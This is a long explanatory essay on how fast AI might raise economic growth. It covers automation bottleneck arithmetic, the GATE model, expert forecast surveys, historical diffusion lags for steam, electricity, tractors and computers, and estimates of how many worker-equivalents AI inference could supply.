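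If freed workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises most when the last tasks are automated. Automating the first 2 per cent of tasks raises output by 4 per cent, while going from 90 to 92 per cent raises it by 56 per cent. If AI progresses slowly to doing nine tenths of all work, it might therefore look like a modest success for years, then have very large effects once it can do the rest. Annual growth also depends on the speed of automation. Making half of all tasks free multiplies output by four, which means growth of about 15 per cent a year if it takes ten years but less than 5 per cent if it takes thirty.

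These numbers assume that AI costs nothing and that there is enough equipment for everyone who changes jobs. They also assume that a former accountant is as good at nursing as a nurse. For some time, the true result for a given f will probably lie between the last two columns, because some people will retrain and others will not.

The value of σ matters just as much. At σ = 0.25, making 90 per cent of tasks free multiplies output by about 22 if workers move to the remaining tasks and by 2.2 if they stay idle. Nobody has observed an economy in which most tasks were free, so any value of σ is an extrapolation from much smaller changes.

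Early automation may also have little effect because, as Jones and Tonetti, economists who study past automation, point out, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the industries they studied. AI prices are falling far faster than that, so the wait should be shorter, but a task may still pass its capability threshold some time before automating it adds much to output.

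### How GATE turns computing into growth

These calculations require someone to choose f. In Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025), f instead depends on how much computing the world buys, which in turn depends on how much the economy produces.

In the model, investment in chips and in research on better chips and software determines the supply of "effective" computing. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips count as twice as much computing. An imaginary planner then divides this computing between training and inference.

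Training determines which tasks AI can do. GATE ranks all tasks from easy to hard. Let C be the effective computing behind the best AI, C₀ the level at which AI starts to automate more than it does today, and T the level at which it can do everything. If f₀ is the share of tasks already automated, then between C₀ and T

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log T − log C₀)

Suppose T is 100,000 times C₀. Each tenfold increase in computing then automates another fifth of the tasks not yet automated at C₀. If computing grew tenfold every two years, full automation would come ten years after C passed C₀. By the bottleneck calculation, most of the rise in output would come in the last two years.

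Inference determines how much of each task AI does. GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" on a task by dividing the computing assigned to it by the amount needed to match one person. Harder tasks need much more computing per worker. AI can also do some tasks slightly too hard for its level of training by using extra inference, up to a limit. Training a bigger model reduces the computing each digital worker needs, but leaves fewer chips to run them on.

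Digital workers, people and ordinary capital together produce the economy's output. The planner spends some of that output on more chips and research, and the cycle repeats. The model also includes physical limits on computing, such as energy and waste heat, and costs for expanding too quickly, both of which slow the cycle.

With its default settings, GATE projects world growth of 23 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls this figure extremely unlikely to be right. 2027 is a month away and US output is growing at ordinary rates, so the default settings were almost certainly wrong about the timing, though they could still be right about the general shape of growth.

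Several of GATE's assumptions help explain the speed. Its planner knows the future and invests whatever is best for consumers in the long run, whereas real investors don't know whether AI will be profitable. By default, workers move instantly from automated tasks to the others, as in the last column of the bottleneck table. GATE also treats office work and manual work alike, so enough computing eventually automates plumbing as well as accounting. Epoch added optional settings, all off by default, for uncertain investors, for developers who cannot capture the full value of their research, and for workers who do not move easily.

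In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, economists reacted to the 23 per cent figure with disbelief. *On not feeling the AGI*, which takes the prospect of very powerful AI more seriously, criticises the model for leaving out regulation, law and social resistance. Epoch's paper acknowledges such omissions, but they are serious for a forecast of timing, because these obstacles are among the main reasons a capable AI might go unused. GATE is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions lead to rapid growth than for predicting when it will happen.

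### Explosive growth, premise by premise

*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists another high estimate, by Korinek and Suh, in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18 per cent a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares this with an earlier version of Acemoglu's estimate, 0.71 per cent, and calls the difference 25-fold. But 0.71 per cent is a total over ten years, so the yearly rates differ more than 200-fold.

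Most of this gap arises because Korinek and Suh ask what would happen if AI could do everything, while Acemoglu asks what AI much like that of 2024 would do in ten years. Korinek's newer paper includes a modest scenario close to Acemoglu's result. Growth could become explosive, at 30 per cent a year or more, only if four premises all hold, so the case for modest growth requires just one of them to be false.

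**AI can replace people at nearly every task.** The bottleneck calculation shows why "nearly every" matters. If AI could do all office work but no manual work, and office work made up half the economy, output could rise enormously, but at most fourfold. Supporters of the explosive view reply that AI able to do all office work would also design robots, though factories would still have to build them.

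**Output can buy more workers.** Today a richer country can build more machines but cannot quickly produce more people, and this keeps growth down. If machines did all the work, the economy could invest in more of them and grow as fast as they multiplied. Let s be the share of output invested, v the capital needed to produce a dollar of output a year, and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. Then

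growth = s ÷ v − δ

Korinek and colleagues put v, the ratio of capital to annual output, at 3.5 and δ, the depreciation rate, at 5 per cent in today's economy. If a quarter of output went into investment and v stayed the same, growth would be only about 2 per cent. For growth of 30 per cent, v would have to fall to about 0.7. Machines that replace people would therefore produce such growth only if they were also very cheap relative to their output. A $40,000 machine that did $100,000 worth of work a year would easily qualify, with a v of 0.4. But power stations, factories and houses need far more capital for each dollar of output, and AI chips go out of date quickly, which raises δ. If δ were 25 per cent, v would have to fall below 0.5 for the economy to grow by 30 per cent.

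**AI speeds up research.** Better technology lowers v and makes growth faster still. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu leaves out this channel, which could be the most important one. It suggests that research relying more heavily on computing could double productivity growth, even without any more dramatic change.

Korinek and colleagues do include research in their model and find that it adds very little by 2030. They assume that research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so if AI makes GDP 5 per cent larger, research spending also rises by 5 per cent. Growth in total factor productivity then rises from 1 per cent a year to at most 1.05 per cent. Even in the extreme scenario, the world's stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. This result assumes that AI helps research only by making the economy larger. The effect could be much bigger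 if AI replaces researchers faster than it replaces other workers, and Korinek and colleagues call their figure a likely lower bound.

How much AI can speed up research also depends on the kind of research. AI can prove a theorem without physical experiments. Aghion and Bunel point out that when AI suggests millions of new materials, someone still has to test them in a laboratory. Most research that raises output is more like testing materials than proving theorems.

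Explosive growth might not happen if governments restrict AI, energy or land runs short, or people don't trust AI with important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu, who set out the case for explosive growth in detail, take these obstacles seriously. They put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about even, assuming someone develops AI that can replace human labour broadly.

The evidence so far supports the case for modest growth over the next few years, because AI still fails at much ordinary work and people use it for only a small share of their hours. It is a much weaker guide to what would happen if the first premise came true.

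### What economists and forecasters expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey that Chivers described, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put these questions to 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It is useful mainly because they asked separately about AI's capabilities and about their economic effects.

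Respondents chose among three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant, and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

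An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are, but firms need not have started using it.

Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 per cent and the public 18 per cent. The table shows median forecasts of average yearly US economic growth over the five years before each date.

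| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth to 2030, expected | Growth to 2030, if rapid | Growth to 2050, expected | Growth to 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Morningstar reports that the median economist expects growth of 2 per cent by 2050 if AI progress is slow. Forecasts for moderate progress fall between the overall growth forecasts and those for rapid progress.

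Some of the survey's probabilities already look out of date. Three months after it closed, METR measured a 16-hour time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, which is beyond the software standard in the slow scenario for 2030. However, METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, and the scenarios also cover robots and cost. Respondents might now expect faster progress, but this would hardly change the economists' growth forecasts. Even if they were certain of rapid progress, their median forecast for 2030 would rise by only 0.8 points.

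The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is hard to reconcile with the bottleneck calculation. Karger and colleagues calculate that US output in 2050 would be 25 per cent larger with rapid progress than in the economists' overall forecast. In the simple model with σ = 0.5, AI would produce a gain of that size by making 20 per cent of tasks free if the workers it replaced stayed idle, or 11 per cent if they moved to other tasks. Yet in the rapid scenario AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, and firms then have 20 years to use it. Part of the difference arises because the overall forecast already includes some gains from AI. To explain the rest, the economists must expect either much tighter bottlenecks than σ = 0.5 implies or that firms will leave much of what AI can do unused for decades.

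The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. For 2050 under rapid progress, the typical economist gave a growth range of 1 to 7 per cent, with a one in ten chance of growth above 7 per cent. The typical AI expert's range was 2.3 to 9.3 per cent. Fewer than 3 per cent of the experts contacted took part, and only two of the economists came from the group chosen for being well known. Weighting the answers for experience and region made little difference, but it cannot correct for people who declined because they found the questions too speculative.

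Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI will become. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the experts' written answers. The reason economists gave most often for expecting modest growth was that electricity, cars and personal computers had all taken decades to raise productivity. Some noted that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth, and others cited shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars.

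## How long earlier technologies took to show their effects

Many economists cite electricity and personal computers as precedents for AI. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning that they spread widely, kept improving and led to further inventions. The diffusion lag, the time between a technology becoming usable and its effects appearing in aggregate statistics, ranged from about 15 to 80 years for steam, factory electricity, tractors and computers. The causes of the delay differed, and some apply to AI better than others.

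### Steam

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. By 1870 it supplied about 90 per cent of the power Britain got from steam, water and wind. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimated how much steam added to growth in output per worker.

The method, growth accounting, adds the gain from giving each worker more steam power to the saving from cheaper steam power. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Britain had about 9.7 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the saving was about £38 million, or 1.8 per cent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

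| Period | Stationary engines (points a year) | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The engines themselves caused most of the delay. Watt's design ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, and a textile mill paid about £20 a year for each horsepower in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines needed only about 40 per cent as much coal, but they needed better boilers. The Lancashire boiler of the early 1840s made these engines worth using in mills, and by 1870 the yearly cost per horsepower had fallen to £8.

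At its peak, steam added only 0.38 percentage points a year. By the detection formula given earlier, a gain of that size would take about 45 years to detect in figures as noisy as today's US ones, but the peak lasted only about 20 years. The estimates leave out indirect gains, such as those from factories clustering in cities. Crafts thinks these gains were probably larger after 1850, so including them would increase steam's estimated contribution without making its effects appear earlier.

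### Electric motors in factories

In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories, and 3 per cent of homes had electric light (David 1990). David's comparison of the electric dynamo with the computer made electricity the standard example of a technology whose benefits took a long time to appear. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share of factory power at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, grew by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929.

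In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many owners at first added a few electric motors, each turning a shaft for a group of machines. This "group drive" left the building much as it was. The larger gains came from "unit drive", where each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, in a light single-storey building with no shafts to support. They could also change one department without shutting down the whole plant.

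Factory owners had good reasons to delay electrification. Replacing old factories that still worked did not pay, and power from central stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which covers North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, reports that factories that electrified became more productive than those that did not. It links the delays to power transmission and finance, so some of these owners were probably waiting for power lines and loans.

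Electricity probably caused much of the surge. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, and capital became more productive where electrification had gone further. But employers also had a strong reason to use labour better, because mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages in the early 1920s were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before.

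### Tractors

Ford's first mass-produced tractor, the Fordson, went on sale in 1917. It was good at ploughing and could pull grain harvesters, but it sat too low to pass over growing corn. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, cites a 1922 study that found such tractors could do 77 per cent of the field work for common grains but only 38 per cent for row crops such as corn. A corn farmer still needed four to six horses for the remaining work, and five or six could work the whole farm without a tractor, so the tractor replaced hardly any horses. In the terms used earlier, tending the growing corn was a bottleneck task.

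International Harvester's Farmall, released in 1925, could do nearly every field job. Using county records, Gross shows that tractors spread first through the wheat states and caught on in the corn states after general-purpose models appeared. About 25 per cent of Midwestern farms had a tractor at the end of the 1920s, 44 per cent in 1940 and 71 per cent in 1950. Lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason tractors spread slowly, because roughly 80 per cent of these farms already had a car when only 25 per cent had a tractor.

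Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that tractors saved labour equal to about 8 per cent of all US farm work in 1944 and 24 per cent of farm employment by 1960. In *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, White estimates that the country would have been almost 10 per cent poorer in 1955 without tractors and the harvesting machines that depended on their technology. That is equivalent to nearly 0.3 percentage points of growth a year from 1917 to 1955.

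People can see a technology's benefits and still have good reason to delay adopting it. Manuelli and Seshadri argue in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* that farmers were sensible to wait, because tractors kept improving and horses became the more expensive choice only when wages rose. Olmstead and Rhode add that the switch was faster than it looks if it is treated as a decision about when to replace existing equipment. A farmer who already owned healthy horses had little reason to get rid of them.

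### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) describes how this offhand remark became the leading economic puzzle of its time, known as the productivity paradox. Kusmin, an economist at the US Department of Agriculture, reports that 28 per cent of workers in US metropolitan areas used a computer on the job in 1984, 39 per cent in 1989 and 49 per cent in 1993. Productivity growth picked up around 1995.

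Growth accounting makes the paradox look much less puzzling. Crafts reproduces estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, and the table divides them into two parts.

| Points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, software and telecoms | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

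When Solow made the remark, information technology already accounted for half of US productivity growth. Its annual contribution was larger than steam's had ever been in Britain. People missed this because growth from other sources had collapsed. David reports that total factor productivity grew by about 1.45 per cent a year from 1929 to 1966 and by 0.04 per cent from 1966 to 1989. A slump elsewhere could hide gains from AI in the same way. Some of information technology's contribution came from making computers more efficiently, rather than from gains to their users.

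Businesses redesigned their processes to make use of information technology. Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, recalls in *The AI Moment?* (2026) that shops used inventory systems to hold less stock and trucking companies used satellite positioning to cut empty journeys. Daly also notes that the figures available in 1995 and 1996 showed no pickup in productivity growth. Later revisions put the start of the pickup before 1995, so part of the apparent delay came from the official statistics.

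Computers were still spreading slowly after productivity growth picked up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002) found that 53.5 per cent of all workers used a computer at work in 2001. The productivity boom lasted about a decade. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) finds that information technology added less to productivity growth after 2004.

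The next table compares the four technologies, using approximate dates. The second-to-last column counts from the version that caught on, such as Watt's engine or the personal computer of 1981. The last column counts from the earliest version or discovery, such as Faraday's work on electricity.

| Technology | Large effects by | Use around then | Years since the version that caught on | Years since the earliest version |
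|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1850 | 47% of power in 1830, 90% in 1870 | 80 | 140 |
| Electricity, US factories | 1920 | Just over 50% of factory power | 40 | 90 |
| Tractors, US | 1944 | 44% of Midwestern farms in 1940, 71% in 1950 | 27 | 42 |
| Computers, US | 1995 | 49% of metropolitan workers in 1993 | 14 | 50 |

### The S-shaped curve

In each case the effects became large when use had reached roughly half of its potential or more. That is also when a new technology tends to spread fastest. Use usually grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain, so its graph looks like a stretched letter S. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

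share of users = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

Here t is the year, m is the year use reaches half its ceiling, and r sets how fast use spreads. If the ceiling is 100 per cent, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year.

Factory electricity fits this curve well. The ratio was about 5 to 95 in 1899 and 50 to 50 in 1919, so it grew by about 16 per cent a year. At that rate, electricity's share would have reached 81 per cent in 1929, and the actual share was nearly 80 per cent.

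The ratio of computer users to non-users among metropolitan workers grew by about 10 per cent a year from 1984 to 1993. Generative AI is spreading much faster. The share of US workers who use it for their job rose from 33 to 45 per cent between August 2024 and May 2026, so the ratio of users to non-users grew by about 34 per cent a year.

Projecting AI use among workers requires knowing what share of them will eventually use it. If all of them will, the present pace leads to 90 per cent in 2034. If only 60 per cent will, a curve fitted to the same two survey results reaches 54 per cent by the middle of 2028 and grows very little after that. Both curves fit the data so far equally well.

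The ceiling on adoption can also rise. Gross distinguishes the scale of diffusion (how many of the potential users have adopted a technology) from its scope (how many uses the technology has). The Farmall widened the tractor's scope, so corn farmers who had good reason not to buy the Fordson became potential customers. An AI model that passes the capability threshold for new tasks would likewise widen AI's scope and add potential users.

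### Adoption and depth of use

Horsepower measures how much of the work a technology does, while the share of farms with a tractor, or of workers with a computer, measures only how many have adopted it. AI in 2026 is about where computers were in 1993, shortly before the boom, when measured by the share of workers who use it. But people use AI in only about 6 per cent of work hours, so by share of work it is closer to factory electricity in 1899.

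The second comparison is the better guide to productivity, because a worker who opens a chatbot twice a week saves little time. If the share of work hours that involve AI followed a logistic curve at the pace at which AI is spreading among workers, it would reach half in about 2035. This is only an illustration, but the time savings that workers report grew at about the same pace, rising by a third in the year to early 2026.

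In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag was shorter for newer technologies. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how heavily they used them.

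The lag in adoption has shortened, but the lag in depth of use may not have. Anyone with an internet connection can use a new AI model soon after its release, unless its developer or a government restricts access. Adapting AI to local conditions may take longer. Gross suggests that the need for such adaptation often slows the spread of technologies to poorer countries.

Countries that adopt a technology to the same extent can still gain different amounts from it. Britain built its national grid later than the United States built its regional networks, but it electrified quickly and had caught up by the end of the 1930s. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937, far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to American managers' experience with high wages and to schools that produced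 workers who could easily learn new routines.

### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity may fall while firms adapt to a general-purpose technology, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt the technology also invest in training, new procedures and reorganisation. National accounts record the cost of this work but miss much of what it produces.

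A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces one unit of output a year. For five years, two of them redesign the firm's procedures instead of making goods. The firm now sells 98 units a year, so its measured productivity is 2 per cent lower. If we value the new procedures at what they cost, the firm is still producing 100 units' worth each year.

In year 6 the two workers return to their old jobs, and the new procedures add 3 units a year. Sales rise from 98 to 103, so measured productivity rises by 5 per cent. But the firm is now using an asset that took ten worker-years to build. If 3 units a year is just a normal return on that asset, after allowing for how fast it goes out of date, true total factor productivity has not changed.

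| | Workers reorganising | Units sold | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1 to 5 | 2 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| From year 6 | 0 | 103 | 103 | 100 |

The example leaves out any increase in true productivity that the technology may bring. Because of the J-curve, early figures understate the gains and later ones overstate them.

Uncounted intangible investment is probably too small to be hiding an AI boom. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an Atlanta Fed survey which implies that American firms will spend about $280 billion on AI-related intangibles in 2026, or about 0.9 per cent of the economy. Even if such spending was zero in 2022 and statisticians have missed all of it since, they have understated annual growth by only about 0.2 percentage points.

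Much more intangible investment may still be needed. Brynjolfsson expects $9 or $10 of it for every dollar of tangible technology (Wells, 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). Large technology companies were expected to spend at least $650 billion on AI in 2026, so a ratio of 9 to 1 would imply nearly $6 trillion, or about a fifth of US output. That seems too high, partly because many of their data centres train models or serve customers abroad. Goldman Sachs estimates that each dollar of computer hardware required at least $1.70 of intangible investment, which would imply about $1.1 trillion for the same spending. The survey's $280 billion is well below both figures.

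Goldman economist Elsie Peng, whose research Lichtenberg describes, compared industries to estimate the J-curve for computers. After the personal computer arrived in 1981, productivity suffered slightly for four years. Gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 points in year 12. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to 1981, AI's gains would become clear around 2030 and peak around 2034. The small effects measured in 2026 would fit that timetable.

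### How well AI fits the pattern

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for a slow transition. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption as separate processes. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change, so the economic effects will take decades even if models improve quickly.

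Some of the best evidence for this comes from a field experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, described by Rinehart (2026) in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*. Workers who used an AI tool spent 31 per cent less time on email, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. People can change how they write emails without asking anyone, but they need their colleagues' agreement to cut meetings. Daly sees a similar limit in banks that use AI to check loan applications but leave the rest of the process unchanged, much as early factory owners installed electric motors but kept the old drive shafts.

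Goldman also finds that spending on reorganisation has so far grown more slowly than it did during the computer boom of the 1990s, although hardware spending has grown faster. Some workers also resist AI. In a survey of 2,400 knowledge workers, 29 per cent admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, but the figure may be too high because the companies behind the survey have a commercial interest in AI adoption.

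Critics of the slow view reply that AI runs on devices people already own. Factories had to wait for power lines and new buildings, while an office can start using AI with a subscription. Wells's adoption figures support this, showing that AI has spread faster than personal computers and the internet had at comparable stages. But already owning the device mainly removes the delay in adoption, and is much weaker evidence of how soon people will use AI for half their work.

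Like all four earlier technologies, AI is improving as it spreads, though its price is falling far faster than theirs did. Whether improvement shortens the lag depends on what is causing the lag. Steam mills needed better boilers and corn farmers needed a better tractor, so faster progress would have helped both. Factory owners in 1910 already had good electric motors but still had to redesign their buildings, and better motors would not have done that for them. AI seems to face both kinds of delay, because it still fails at much ordinary work and people leave much of what it can do unused.

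Rapid improvement can delay a technology's effects. A farmer who expected a better tractor next year had a reason to wait, and a firm that expects a much better AI model may put off redesigning its work around the current one. This matters less for everyday use, because subscribers get the new model without having to throw anything away.

A larger improvement may also make firms more willing to reorganise. Rinehart, drawing on research by the economists Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, suggests asking how much know-how firms have built up around their present methods, and how much better AI is than those methods. A firm that switches too early gives up know-how for a small gain. If AI became far better, a firm that waited would miss out on more, and rivals without old routines to protect could take its customers. The lag therefore depends partly on AI's capability.

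The most important reply is that AI can do some of the integration itself. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but an AI agent can connect old databases, write instructions for staff and test a new procedure. If agents did this work well, integration, which was the slowest part of earlier transitions, would go faster. The evidence so far is mixed. AI has taken over some tasks at Epoch AI and OpenAI, but no model in Epoch's tests met Epoch's standard for employees.

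Goldman finds that firms are spending little on reorganisation, which may be because they aren't reorganising much or because AI has made it cheap. If cheap reorganisation were common, productivity should already be rising at many firms, but 89 per cent of executives in the four-country survey reported no effect. It is therefore more likely, for now, that firms aren't reorganising much. That could change quickly if agents became reliable enough to take over the work of reorganising, and none of the earlier technologies offers a precedent for that.

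### How much four cases can prove

Four cases are a small sample, and they are not fully independent. American factories adopted electric motors in some of the same decades that farms adopted tractors, and changes in wages affected both. Economists also study these technologies because they succeeded, so the sample leaves out promising inventions that failed.

The lags fell from 80 years to 40, 27 and 14 when counted from the version of each technology that caught on. Four lags in random order would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling at every step, which suggests that lags have shortened. But the trend is less clear when they are counted from the earliest version, which gives 140, 90, 42 and 50 years. The lag for AI also depends on the starting point. Daly traces AI's origins to the 1940s and 1950s, which would make the wait about 70 years already, while ChatGPT is only four years old.

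David and Wright warned in 1999 against using the history of electricity to predict the future of computers. They thought this history could show that disappointment with computers was premature, but not that a productivity surge had to follow or when it would come. The surge had already begun. It faded within about a decade, which people would not have predicted from the history of electricity either.

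## How much inference one person's work requires

Productivity in American factories surged once electric motors supplied about half of their power. AI would be used to a comparable extent if it did about half of office work. To calculate how much inference that would take, we need a rate for converting tokens into labour. Estimates of this rate differ by a factor of more than a thousand, partly because they are based on counts of different types of token.

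The unit for this conversion is the worker-equivalent, the inference needed to do what one person does in a working day, on tasks the AI can do. For any supplier of AI,

worker-equivalents = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens needed per workday

In October 2025, Epoch AI used this formula to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. The estimates for the same chips ranged from 100,000 to 80 million, depending on the method.

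### How many tokens OpenAI could produce

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44 per cent of them, or 480,000, for inference. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so at full speed these chips would do about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Because the chips often wait for data from memory, Epoch assumed that they reach only 5 to 30 per cent of full speed, which gives roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

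GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably used 50 to 300 billion parameters per token. At two FLOP per parameter, that makes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch also estimated daily tokens from ChatGPT use, which was about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, that comes to 16 trillion tokens. Software developers who connect to the model directly might add another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

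The weakest part of this estimate is its 4,000 tokens per message. That is about 3,000 words, far more than most chatbot replies, so it makes sense only if it includes hidden reasoning, input or both. Epoch points out that Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day. But Google's total probably includes input, so it only weakly supports an estimate of output.

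OpenAI's later disclosures support the chip count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the company's computing capacity at 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. Growth at a steady rate between those dates would give about 1.1 to 1.2 million in autumn 2025.

### Thought, tasks and the brain

People say and write only a small part of what they think, so Epoch AI first used the speed of thought, which it puts at about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours, that is about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

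This method treats one token from GPT-5 as worth one token of human thought, which is often wrong. GPT-5 can translate a page with far fewer tokens than a human translator would need. On other tasks, it may write thousands of tokens to find a mistake that an expert would see at once.

Another way to estimate this is to measure how many tokens a model uses on tasks of known length. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday would therefore take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would be enough for a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch prices these as output tokens, at $10 per million, so an hour's work costs $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer.

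Some older estimates divide the available computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it needs about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, and OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP would support only about 100,000 people. This calculation assumes each brain works 24 hours a day. Using an eight-hour day, as the other methods do, raises the answer to about 350,000.

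The three methods give different results because they assume very different amounts of computing per person. The last column of the table shows the amount each assumes for an eight-hour day, using Epoch's range for GPT-5's computing per token.

| Method | Needed for one person | Workers from OpenAI's chips | FLOP per second while working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million | 1 to 5 trillion |
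| Tasks of known length | 0.8–8 million tokens a day | 2.4–24 million | 3 to 170 trillion |
| Computing power of the brain | 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day | 100,000 | 1,000 trillion |

Nobody knows how much computing would match a brain. If the true figure were a hundred times higher than 10¹⁵, the brain method would give 1,000 workers, and if it were a hundred times lower, 10 million. The method was more useful before there were capable models to measure. GPT-5 could do some hour-long software tasks with less than a fifth of the computing that the brain method assumes, so the assumption is too high for those tasks. For tasks that no model can do, the method gives a number of workers but no evidence that they could do the work.

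Epoch's final estimate leaves out the brain-based method and combines the other two. Its median is 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch describes the brain-based figure of 100,000 as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but it is only about 70 times smaller than the median. The median is close to the middle of the range from METR's tasks, which is reasonable because only that method uses records of finished work. The top of the interval requires favourable assumptions about both halves of the formula. At 240,000 tokens per workday, OpenAI's chips would have to produce about 70 trillion tokens a day to reach it, and even 80 million workers would fall short.

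With 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and everything else unchanged, the median would rise from 7 million to about 11 million. The uncertainty about tokens per workday is much larger than a year's growth in chips.

Earlier forecasters had counted AI workers in a similar way. *Counting AGIs* describes an estimate by Tom Davidson, who assumed that the chips used to train GPT-4 could then run it. Those chips had supplied about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, enough for 3 million tokens a second. Davidson took 10 tokens a second as the human rate, which gave 300,000 copies. That rate comes to 288,000 tokens over eight hours, so his method is close to the speed-of-thought method and has the same weakness.

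Forecasts for more capable AI have been much higher. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, expected AI to do the work of perhaps 100 million people soon after it could do nearly any professional's job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected millions of copies of a model, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Both forecasts assume that the AI can do the work, while Epoch's estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

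### Tokens per workday in 2026

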